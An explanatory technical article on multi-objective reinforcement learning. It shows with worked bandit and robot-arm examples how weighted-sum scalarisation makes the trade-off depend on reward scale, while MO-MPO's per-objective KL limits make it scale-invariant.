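# Linear scalarisation and scale-invariant combination of objectives in multi-objective reinforcement learning

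## The policy update that both schemes share

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several reward functions at once. These often conflict, but the agent has only one policy for all of them.

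A robot arm may have to insert a peg into a hole while using little energy and keeping the force on its wrist low. Task progress is measured as a score, energy in kilowatt-hours and force in newtons, with no set rate for converting one into another. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained a real arm on two of these objectives, insertion and wrist force. Their insertion reward never exceeds 1 in a time step. Their force penalty is the sum of the absolute forces along three axes, and it can reach 35 in a single step before the safety limits (15 newtons on each horizontal axis, 5 on the vertical one) end the episode. Videos published with the paper show both a rough solution, in which the policy locates the hole by bumping the peg against its side, and a gentle one, in which the policy first positions the peg above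 the hole. An engineer needs a way to tell the learning algorithm which objective matters more, and by how much.

The usual way to combine objectives is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum of the rewards. DeepMind researchers proposed two alternatives, both built on a single-objective algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). A 2020 paper introduced multi-objective MPO (MO-MPO), and *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Distillation of a Mixture of Experts (DiME). Both algorithms compute one improved action distribution per objective and then merge the distributions. Preferences are set in MO-MPO by limiting how far each objective may pull its distribution from the current policy, and in DiME by choosing weights for the merging.

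### Several rewards, one policy

The formal setting is a multi-objective Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in having $N$ reward functions $r_1(s,a), \dots, r_N(s,a)$, one per objective. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

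For objective $k$, the Q-function is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_k(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The state's value, $V_k(s)$, is the average of $Q_k(s,a)$ over actions drawn from the policy. The advantage, $A_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - V_k(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state for objective $k$. *V-MPO* (2019) uses the policy improvement theorem, by which switching to the action with the highest advantage can improve the policy as long as some state the agent visits has an action with a positive advantage.

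A very small problem will serve as the running example. It has one state and three actions, and the episode ends after one action, so each Q-value is simply the reward. (Problems of this kind go by the name of multi-armed bandits, and the actions by the name of arms.)

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 4 |
| right | 4 | 1 |
| up | 3 | 3 |

The example follows one in the MO-MPO paper, where left also earns [1, 4]. The values for right and up are illustrative.

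One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the example, always going left, always going right and always going up are all on the front. Tossing a coin between left and right is not, because it earns [2.5, 2.5] on average and always going up beats that on both objectives. A mixture can also dominate a single action. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) describes three arms with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε), where ε is a small positive number. No single arm dominates the third, but alternating between the first two earns (½, ½) on average, which is far better on both objectives. The front can therefore differ depending on whether one compares actions or policies, and here it always refers to policies.

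Every move along the front improves one objective and worsens another, so the rewards alone cannot determine which of the front's policies to use. That choice requires a preference, a statement of how much each objective should count. Sometimes the preference can be based on prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses a case in which economists can price the working time that commuters lose, and pollution has a price because polluters must buy credits. Both objectives can then be converted into money and combined in a single reward function, at least while the prices hold. If the prices could change, a planner may prefer to compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for any price. The force on a robot's wrist has no such price, so the engineer has to put the preference into numbers some other way.

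### Measuring how far a policy moves

MPO controls the size of each policy change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new distribution $q$ and a current policy $\pi$ in one state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose there are two actions and the current policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of $0.6 \log 1.2 + 0.4 \log 0.8 \approx 0.02$. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 produces about 0.37, and always choosing one action produces $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A limit of 0.01, a typical setting in the MO-MPO experiments, would let the favoured action's probability rise from 0.5 to about 0.57. For small shifts in probability, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift.

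The order of the two distributions matters. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.37 when the first distribution supplies the averaging weights and about 0.51 when the second does. MPO uses both orders, at different points. More important for what follows, the formula contains only probabilities, not quantities with units such as kilowatt-hours or newtons.

### One round of MPO

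In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) derived MPO by treating control as statistical inference. They assumed future success and asked which actions the agent had most likely taken to achieve it, rather than which actions maximise future reward. The resulting algorithm cycles through evaluation, improvement and projection.

Evaluation means estimating the Q-function of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The algorithm learns this Q-function from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so it can reuse experience that older versions of the policy collected.

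The improvement step looks for an action distribution $q(a|s)$ with the highest expected Q-value, on condition that its KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, averaged over states, stays below a limit $\epsilon$. For a single state the problem is short enough to solve by hand. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the limit and maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \eta\Big(\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} - \epsilon\Big)$$

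over distributions $q$. Setting the derivative for each $q(a)$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log\big(q(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big) = Q(a)/\eta + \text{constant}$. Exponentiate, and the improved distribution is

$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

Each action keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its Q-value, and a final division makes the probabilities sum to one. The number $\eta$ is the temperature. MPO finds it by minimising a convex function of one variable,

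$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over states from the replay buffer. With continuous actions an integral takes the place of the sum.

Running the step on objective 1 of the example alone, from a policy that gives each action a third, shows what the temperature does.

| Temperature | left | right | up | Expected reward | KL from old policy |
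|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 2.82 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 3.64 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.098 |

A high temperature shrinks the differences between Q-values to almost nothing before the exponential is applied, so the new distribution stays close to the old one. Lowering the temperature magnifies these differences until the best action has nearly all the probability. Every row improves on the old policy, which earned 2.67. The rows differ in how much they rely on the current Q-values, which are often wrong early in training. Here, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 corresponds to a temperature of about 8.6.

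Abdolmaleki and colleagues first chose the temperature directly, using a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. They then switched to setting a hard limit on the KL divergence and solving for the temperature, because the relative scale of reward and KL divergence is arbitrary, which makes the coefficient hard to choose. The hard limit was a convenience for a single objective, but it becomes the central idea when there are several.

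Adding the same number to the Q-values of all actions in a state multiplies every factor by the same amount, which the normalisation cancels, so advantages give the same distribution as Q-values. The same temperature is used in every state because the limit applies to the average over states. The distribution therefore changes more in states where the actions' Q-values differ more.

The improved distribution exists only as a list of weights on sampled states and actions. The MO-MPO implementation, for instance, takes batches of 512 states by default and draws 20 actions for each from the old policy. A robot needs a policy that covers every state it may meet, and the projection step provides one by fitting the policy network $\pi_\theta$ to the weighted samples:

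$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a q(a|s)\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\Big]$$

This is ordinary supervised learning in which actions with larger weights count for more, and it amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. A second limit, on the divergence between the old and new networks, keeps the network from overfitting to a few sampled actions. The network also restricts the policy's shape. For continuous control, it typically outputs a Gaussian, which has a single peak even when $q$ has several.

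### A separate Q-function for each objective

With several objectives, MO-MPO and DiME perform the improvement step once per objective, each time using that objective's own $Q_k$. These can't be recovered from a single Q-function for the weighted sum, so both algorithms train a separate critic (a network that estimates a Q-function) for each objective. This design goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), in which each subagent has its own reward function and sends its Q-values for every available action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum.

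Training each critic with standard Q-learning can make its Q-values too high. The target for critic $k$ is $r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action that is best for objective $k$. This target is reasonable when there is only one objective, because the agent will take that action. When several objectives share a policy, the agent may well take a different action, and the target then overestimates the future reward for objective $k$. Russell and Zimdars described this error as an "illusion of control".

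Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can stay put, collect reward $r_1$ for the first objective, or collect $r_2$ for the second, and collecting either ends the episode. Let both rewards be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. Each critic's value for staying is 0.9, which assumes that the agent will collect that critic's reward on the next turn. The summed value is 1.8 for staying and 1 for collecting either reward, so the agent stays. The values are the same on every turn, so it never earns anything. With equal rewards this happens whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, and Laroche and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the choice does not fix it. The problem arises because each critic takes its own maximum before the arbitrator adds the values. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and the two are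 equal only when a single action is best for all the critics.

The remedy is to train every critic to evaluate the policy that actually acts. The target becomes $r_k + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[Q_k(s',a')]$, with the same $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for all objectives. If the current policy always stays put, staying now has a total value of 0 across the critics and collecting a reward has a total value of 1, so the next improvement step moves the agent off the spot. Russell and Zimdars used Sarsa, a learning rule that takes its target from the next action the agent chooses, and found that the sum-maximising arbitrator then reaches a globally optimal policy, whereas with local Q-learning it does not. MO-MPO and DiME also evaluate the policy correctly, but they merge distributions instead of maximising a sum, so the optimality guarantee does not carry over to them.

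Separate critics may help even a learner that maximises only the weighted sum. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run with a penalty on large actions. One version used a single critic for the combined reward, and the other kept the two objectives separate. Both maximised a weighted sum, but the single-critic policies incurred twice the action penalty for similar task rewards. Some of the gain may come from using an exact penalty rather than an estimate, because the version with separate objectives computed the penalty directly from the action instead of learning it.

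## How a weighted sum lets reward scales change the trade-off

Once each objective has its own Q-function, the simplest way to get a single improvement step is to add the Q-functions together. The engineer gives every objective a weight $w_k$ of zero or more, the weights sum to one, and the MPO update runs on the total:

$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_k w_k\,Q_k(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)$$

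A single KL limit on $q$ sets the temperature, and the projection step is unchanged. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call this scalarised MPO. It was their main baseline for MO-MPO because the two differ only in the improvement step.

Now multiply the reward for objective $k$ by a positive constant $c$. A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, so $Q_k$ grows by the same factor, and its term in the exponent becomes $w_k(c\,Q_k) = (c\,w_k)\,Q_k$. Multiplying an objective by $c$ is therefore the same as multiplying its weight by $c$. To compare the result with the stated weights, divide by the new total:

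$$\tilde w_k = \frac{c_k w_k}{\sum_j c_j w_j}$$

One setting for the peg-insertion arm put a weight of 0.95 on the task and 0.05 on wrist force. Suppose the force sensor reported tenths of a newton instead of newtons. Every force reading would be ten times larger, so the force term would have an effective coefficient of 0.5 against the task's 0.95. Its effective share would rise from 0.05 to 0.5/1.45, or about 0.34, even though the robot and the engineer's preference were unchanged.

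### The three-action example under weights

Repeating the update compounds the exponential factors until nearly all the probability is on the action with the highest weighted sum. So for the three-action example, we only need to compare the sums, first with the original rewards and then with objective 1's rewards multiplied by 20.

| Weights | left | right | up | Choice | left (×20) | right (×20) | up (×20) | Choice (×20) |
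|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | up | 12.0 | 40.5 | 31.5 | right |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | right | 18.4 | 72.1 | 54.3 | right |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | left | 5.6 | 8.9 | 8.7 | right |

After the rescaling, all three preferences lead to the same action, including the one that puts nine tenths of the weight on objective 2. In the original units, the best action is right when objective 1 has more than two thirds of the weight, left when it has less than one third, and up in between. In the last row, multiplying objective 1 by 20 turns weights of 0.1/0.9 into an effective 0.69/0.31, just past the two-thirds threshold.

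Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the same shift when they ran scalarised MPO on a problem of this form, starting from a uniform policy with a KL limit of 0.01. With the original rewards it converged to up, right and left for the three weight settings. With the first objective multiplied by 20, it chose right for equal weights and for 0.1/0.9 as well. The Q-values in this test were exact, so estimation error cannot account for the change. (A tenfold larger action penalty also kept scalarised policies for a simulated humanoid from earning a high task reward.)

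An engineer who knows about the factor of 20 can correct for it by changing the weights. Up is still the choice if the stated weight on objective 1 lies between about 0.024 and 0.091. But that range covers only a fifteenth of the possible weights, down from a third, and the engineer has to know the scales or search to find it. Even a preference as simple as "both matter equally" has no standard translation into weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that giving each of $K$ objectives a weight of $1/K$ is only appropriate if the rewards have similar scales. Their own searches covered different ranges of penalty weights for different tasks, from 0 to 0.15 for the running humanoid and from 0 to 0.9 for two tasks with a robot hand.

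### Differences between actions, not averages

An objective's influence depends on how much its Q-values differ between actions in the same state. Dividing the updated probability of action $a$ by that of action $b$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q(a|s)}{q(b|s)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(b|s)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k w_k\big[Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,b)\big]$$

Only differences appear on the right-hand side, so a constant added to every action's Q-value cancels, as it did with a single objective. An objective with a Q-value of 1,000 for every action therefore has no influence, whatever its weight, while one whose Q-values range from 0 to 3 can determine which action is chosen.

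Scalarised MPO applies its KL limit to the sum, so the limit doesn't prevent the problem. The next table shows one improvement step in the example, starting from a uniform policy, with equal weights and a KL limit of 0.01.

| Rewards | Weighted sums (left, right, up) | Temperature | New probabilities (left, right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 1.7 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Both objectives × 20 | 50, 50, 60 | 34 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
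| Objective 1 × 20 | 12, 40.5, 31.5 | 82 | 0.27, 0.38, 0.34 |

If both objectives grow by the same factor, so does the temperature, and the new policy is the same. If only one grows, the temperature still keeps the KL divergence at 0.01, but the probability shifts to a different action. A single KL limit controls how far the policy moves, but not the relative influence of each objective on the direction.

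Some designers want reward scales to affect the trade-off. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that updates the policy directly from advantages, and standard implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to unit variance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) adapts this to several objectives by centring each objective's advantages and then dividing all of them by one common number, chosen so that their sum has unit variance. This removes the common scale but keeps the ratios between objectives, which the method would lose if it standardised each objective separately. Keeping the ratios makes sense if the designer set the relative sizes of the rewards on purpose, but it also preserves any differences that are accidents of measurement.

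### Why one correction may not last

The algorithm learns each objective's Q-function while it trains the policy, so the spreads of the Q-functions change during training. An engineer therefore can't rely on measuring the spreads once and adjusting the weights to match.

In one of the MO-MPO tasks, a robot hand earns a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force and incurs a "pain" penalty for hitting objects at high speed. Until the hand has pressed the block hard enough a few times, the task critic has almost no reward to learn from, so its Q-values are nearly the same for every action. The penalty critic has useful data from the first collisions. Suppose the spread of Q-values across actions is 0.01 for the task and 1 for the penalty early on, and 1 for both later. Equal weights then give the task about a hundredth of the influence early on and half of it later.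 Weights that corrected the early imbalance would later give the task about 100 times the penalty's influence.

The single KL limit makes this worse. The temperature falls until the policy changes by the full amount allowed, so early steps are as large as later ones, and almost all of the change in those early steps goes towards reducing the penalty. In this task, the policy can therefore learn to keep the hand still before it learns how much reward pressing the block earns.

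The training curves fit this account. On the real arm, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that scalarised MPO with weights of 0.95/0.05 and 0.8/0.2 learned only one objective early in training. In the pressing task, scalarised policies also quickly learned either to earn the task reward or to avoid the penalty, but not both. The evidence from the arm is thin because only one policy was trained per setting, and the curves show rewards rather than the spread of the Q-values. The arm's task reward was also not sparse, because it rose as the peg approached a position above the hole. A nearly flat Q-function is therefore a possible cause of the early imbalance, but probably not the only one.

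### Rescaling the rewards beforehand

The obvious fix is to put the rewards on a common scale before training. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) do this in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* for a hybrid lorry with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and nitrogen oxide emissions. They divide each cost by a fixed reference value for the vehicle so that it lies between 0 and 1. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the range from recorded data instead. For each trajectory, it finds the lowest and highest rewards among trajectories with similar preferences, then subtracts the lowest from the trajectory's own reward and divides by the difference between the two.

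This solves the problem of units, because the ratio of the force to its reference value is the same whether both are in newtons or tenths of a newton. It also makes equal weights a sensible first guess. However, someone has to know or measure the range of each reward in advance, and extreme values can distort that range. If two reasonable policies for the robot arm differ by 3.5 in their force penalty, dividing by the per-step maximum of 35 reduces the difference to 0.1, while the insertion reward may still vary over its whole range from 0 to 1.

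Equal reward ranges also don't guarantee equal spreads in the Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to about 100 over a long episode, whereas a reward of 1 for finishing the task contributes at most 1. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, yet the first can have a hundred times the influence. When the rewards are penalties, subtracting the minimum adds a positive amount to every step, which can give the agent a reason to delay finishing a task that ends on success.

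Fixed constants also cannot adjust as the range of returns changes during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) updates each objective's minimum and maximum return as training proceeds, but under such adaptive normalisation the same weight can represent different trade-offs at different times.

### When the weights are real exchange rates

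Dividing each reward by its range assumes that a move from worst to best on one objective is worth the same as a move from worst to best on the other. If the objectives already share a unit, that assumption may be wrong, and the rescaling discards information. The transport planner with prices for commuters' time and pollution can add the two. If the price of pollution credits doubles, the pollution objective doubles, and the policy ought to change. A scale-invariant method would keep the same policy unless the planner also changed the stated preference.

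A weighted sum also defines one fixed objective before training begins. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that linear scalarisation with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $\sum_k w_k r_k$. Any single-objective algorithm can therefore maximise it, with whatever guarantees it has, and two trained policies can be compared by a single number. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, attribute the method's wide use to its simplicity but note that it cannot find the interior of a concave front.

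Rownak and colleagues give a mathematical version of this case. Their algorithm is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the policy several times under the same conditions and scores each run against the others in the group. Standardising the scores after adding up the weighted costs keeps the stated weights. Standardising each cost first, by dividing it by its spread $s_k$ within the group, replaces them with

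$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k/s_k}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

With equal weights and spreads of 1 and 4, the effective weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The spreads depend on the current policy, so the effective weights change from one update to the next without anyone choosing them. They match the stated weights only if all objectives with positive weight have the same spread. This argument holds for the lorry because the reference values had already put the costs on a meaningful common scale. It doesn't help an engineer without such values, whose stated weights were arbitrary to begin with.

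### How much current work still uses a weighted sum

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report that many methods that look like alternatives to a weighted sum contain one. They compared the updates of six existing algorithms and concluded that all of them rely on linear scalarisation. The weighted sum is easy to see in some of them. PG-MORL trains many policies, each on a weighted reward, and contributes a way of predicting which weights to train next. GPI-LS also keeps a set of policies and picks the action with the highest weighted Q-value. CAPQL trains one network for all preferences and adds a stabilising term to the reward, but its policy still maximises a weighted Q-value.

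The other three are less clear-cut. C-MORL maximises one objective while keeping the rest above set thresholds. It enforces the thresholds with Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights on the other objectives in the update, and it adjusts these multipliers during training. MOPPO normalises each objective's advantages before adding them. PCRL starts from a weighted sum and then alters the update where the objectives' gradients conflict.

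Ambadkar and colleagues are right about the form of these updates, but users have to specify different things for different methods. C-MORL users set thresholds without knowing in advance what weights will result. MOPPO applies its weights to normalised advantages, so it is subject to the distortion that Rownak and colleagues describe. Only methods that put fixed weights on the original rewards maximise a quantity stated beforehand, and for the same reason their results depend on the scale of those rewards.

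Ambadkar and colleagues' algorithm, D3PO, keeps the weighted sum but applies it later in the calculation. They argue that adding advantages early loses information when the objectives disagree. In the three-action example with a uniform policy, the advantage of left is −1.67 for objective 1 and +1.33 for objective 2. With equal weights, these sum to −0.17, and almost 90 per cent of the weighted magnitude cancels. On their benchmarks, early addition removed as much as 50 to 65 per cent. This cancellation is not an error in itself, because for someone who values both objectives equally, left is only slightly worse than the policy's average action.

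Combining the objectives before clipping rather than after it changes the gradient only where PPO clips. Once an action's probability has risen past a set ratio to its old value, PPO sets the gradient to zero if the action's advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, the gradient remains and lowers the probability. Adding the objectives' advantages first therefore removes the whole gradient past that ratio when the total is positive, even if one objective's advantage is negative. D3PO clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards, so the objective with the negative advantage still contributes.

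To test this, Ambadkar and colleagues ran D3PO with the weights applied early and compared the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point. It fell from 376,000 to 150,000 on a simulated humanoid but only from 130,000 to 123,000 on a one-legged hopper, so the benefit of applying the weights later depends heavily on the task. Later weighting helps PPO optimise for given weights, but it would not by itself cancel a factor of 20 on one reward. D3PO handles differences in scale separately, by normalising each objective's rewards and advantages before the policy update, so its weights, like MOPPO's, apply to rescaled quantities.

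### Weights on learned rewards

An exchange rate needs two quantities with fixed units, and rewards learned from human judgements may not have them. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who compares two trajectories and either prefers one, calls them equal, or calls them incomparable because each is better in some respect. From these answers they infer one reward per objective. With two objectives, even ideal data don't determine which learned reward belongs to which objective. The data determine the average of the two rewards, but the difference between them only up to an unknown factor $c$.

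Suppose the labels are right. A weight $w$ on the first learned reward then acts as a weight of

$$\tilde w = \tfrac12 + c\,\big(w - \tfrac12\big)$$

on the first true reward. If $c$ is 0.25, a stated 0.9/0.1 is really 0.6/0.4. In the three-action example the engineer would get up instead of right, and no other weighting would help, because even 1/0 only reaches 0.625 and right needs more than two thirds. The learned rewards themselves show why. They would be (2.125, 2.875) for left, (2.875, 2.125) for right and (3, 3) for up, so up now looks better than both alternatives on both objectives.

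With three or more objectives, the comparisons constrain the learned rewards even less, and a weight on one learned reward can apply to a mixture of several true ones. However, Drago and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for the equally weighted learned rewards exactly when it is optimal for the equally weighted true ones. This result depends on their model of the expert, in which the odds of preferring one trajectory to the other depend on the unweighted sum of the differences across objectives. Equal weighting is therefore an assumption about how the expert judges, made before any data are collected.

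## Giving each objective its own KL limit

MO-MPO replaces the weights with limits on the KL divergence, which has no units. The engineer sets a KL limit $\epsilon_k$ for each objective $k$, and the improvement step solves one problem per objective:

$$\max_{q_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a q_k(a|s)\,Q_k(s,a)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big] \le \epsilon_k$$

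No other objective's Q-values appear, so this is the single-objective MPO problem with its own Q-function and its own limit. The solution is again $q_k(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\exp(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k)$, and the temperature $\eta_k$ minimises the same convex dual function with $Q_k$ and $\epsilon_k$ put in:

$$g_k(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon_k + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta\big)\Big]$$

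The second term is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values. It approaches the largest Q-value in each state when $\eta$ is near zero, and the policy's average Q-value when $\eta$ is large. On its own it would push the minimum towards an infinite temperature, and the term $\eta\,\epsilon_k$ prevents that. Differentiating shows how the two terms together enforce the limit:

$$g_k'(\eta) = \epsilon_k - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_k^{\eta}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\big]$$

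Here $q_k^{\eta}$ is the distribution that a trial temperature $\eta$ produces. If its divergence exceeds the limit, the slope is negative, so the minimum lies at a higher temperature and a flatter distribution. If the divergence is below the limit, the minimum lies at a lower temperature. At the minimum itself the divergence equals $\epsilon_k$. (The exception is a limit so generous that even putting all the probability on the best action stays within it. From a uniform policy over three actions, that takes a limit of log 3, about 1.1.)

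The old policy has zero divergence from itself, so it always satisfies the limit. The expected $Q_k$ under $q_k$ is therefore at least as high as under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, though $q_k$ may well be worse for the other objectives. The projection step then fits a single policy network to all the $q_k$ together.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also derive this step by treating control as inference, as they had done for MPO. For each objective, they assume a yes-or-no event, "the policy has improved on objective $k$", whose probability after an action is proportional to $\exp(Q_k/\alpha_k)$ for a constant $\alpha_k$. Multiplying the old policy by this probability, following Bayes' rule, gives the formula for $q_k$. As in MPO, the engineer sets a KL limit instead of choosing $\alpha_k$ by hand.

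### Why the scale cancels

Suppose someone multiplies the reward for objective $k$ by a positive constant $c$, so that $Q_k$ becomes $cQ_k$. Evaluate the new dual at a temperature of $c\eta$:

$$c\eta\,\epsilon_k + c\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,Q_k(s,a)}{c\,\eta}\Big)\Big] = c\,g_k(\eta)$$

If $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$ are both multiplied by a positive constant $c$, the constant cancels inside the exponential and the whole dual is multiplied by $c$. Multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so if $\eta_k$ minimised the old dual, $c\,\eta_k$ minimises the new one. The improved distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\exp\big(cQ_k/(c\eta_k)\big) = \pi_{\text{old}}\exp(Q_k/\eta_k)$, as before.

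The same conclusion follows from the constrained problem without using the dual. The constraint contains only probabilities, so rescaling the reward does not change which distributions are allowed, and the distribution that maximises a quantity also maximises $c$ times that quantity.

The table below shows the step for the three-action example, starting from a uniform policy. The last column is the average of $q_1$ and $q_2$, which is the projection step's target in a problem with one state.

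| KL limits | Objective 1's rewards | $\eta_1$ | $\eta_2$ | $q_1$ (left, right, up) | $q_2$ (left, right, up) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 / 0.01 | original | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0.272, 0.385, 0.343 | 0.385, 0.272, 0.343 | 0.329, 0.329, 0.343 |
| 0.01 / 0.01 | × 20 | 172 | 8.6 | 0.272, 0.385, 0.343 | 0.385, 0.272, 0.343 | 0.329, 0.329, 0.343 |
| 0.01 / 0.002 | × 20 | 172 | 19.5 | 0.272, 0.385, 0.343 | 0.356, 0.305, 0.338 | 0.314, 0.345, 0.341 |

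With equal limits, $q_1$ raises the expected reward on objective 1 from 2.67 to 2.84 in the original units and lowers it on objective 2 from 2.67 to 2.50. The other distribution does the reverse. Up is the only action that gains probability in both, so the average favours up. Multiplying objective 1's rewards by 20 multiplies $\eta_1$ by 20 and changes nothing else. Cutting the limit for objective 2 to 0.002 makes right the most likely action. (The pull of an objective grows roughly with the square root of its limit, so a fivefold difference in limits gives objective 1 a little over twice the pull.)

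Abdolmaleki and colleagues repeated the step until the policy converged. The converged MO-MPO policy chose *up* with equal limits, *right* with limits of 0.01/0.002, and *left* with limits of 0.002/0.01. These choices stayed the same when they multiplied objective 1 by 20, whereas scalarised MPO had then chosen *right* for all three preferences.

If the critics and temperatures are exact, the result extends to a whole training run. Identical improved distributions give an identical new policy, whose Q-functions again differ only by the factor $c$, so the next round is the same too. The temperatures also adjust as the spread of Q-values changes during training. If a task's spread grows from 0.01 to 1, as in the block-pressing illustration, its temperature rises about a hundredfold and its distribution keeps the same divergence throughout. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compare this with adaptive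 normalisation, which earlier work used to make an agent care equally about several tasks. MO-MPO normalises each objective in a similar way but also allows unequal preferences.

The proof covers only multiplication by a positive constant. Added constants also cancel, but other transformations change the result. For example, squaring objective 1's rewards turns 1, 4 and 3 into 1, 16 and 9. The actions keep their order, but up is now relatively further behind right, and at a limit of 0.01 its probability in $q_1$ falls from 0.343 to 0.333. Similarly, the robot arm's insertion reward passes the distance to the hole through a squashing function, and a different function would give a different $q_k$ under the same limit.

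### The algorithm as run

In a real task the algorithm works with samples, as MPO does. Separate processes run recent copies of the policy and store each transition in the replay buffer, along with a reward for every objective and the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. Meanwhile a learner process repeats these steps:

1. Draw $L$ states from the buffer and sample $M$ actions for each from the old policy. All objectives use the same samples.
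2. Evaluate each critic on every sampled pair. With the default settings this produces 10,240 Q-values per objective.
3. For each objective, adjust $\eta_k$ by a gradient step that lowers the sampled version of the dual,
$$\eta_k\,\epsilon_k + \frac{\eta_k}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\big(Q_k^{ij}/\eta_k\big)\Big)$$
where $Q_k^{ij}$ is the Q-value of action $j$ in state $i$.
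4. Give each sampled action a weight proportional to $\exp(Q_k^{ij}/\eta_k)$, normalised within its state. The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}$ drops out because the samples already occur with the old policy's frequencies.
5. Take a gradient step that fits the policy network to the weighted actions of all objectives.
6. Update the critics.

After a fixed number of these steps (200 by default, 100 on the real arm), the new network replaces the old policy.

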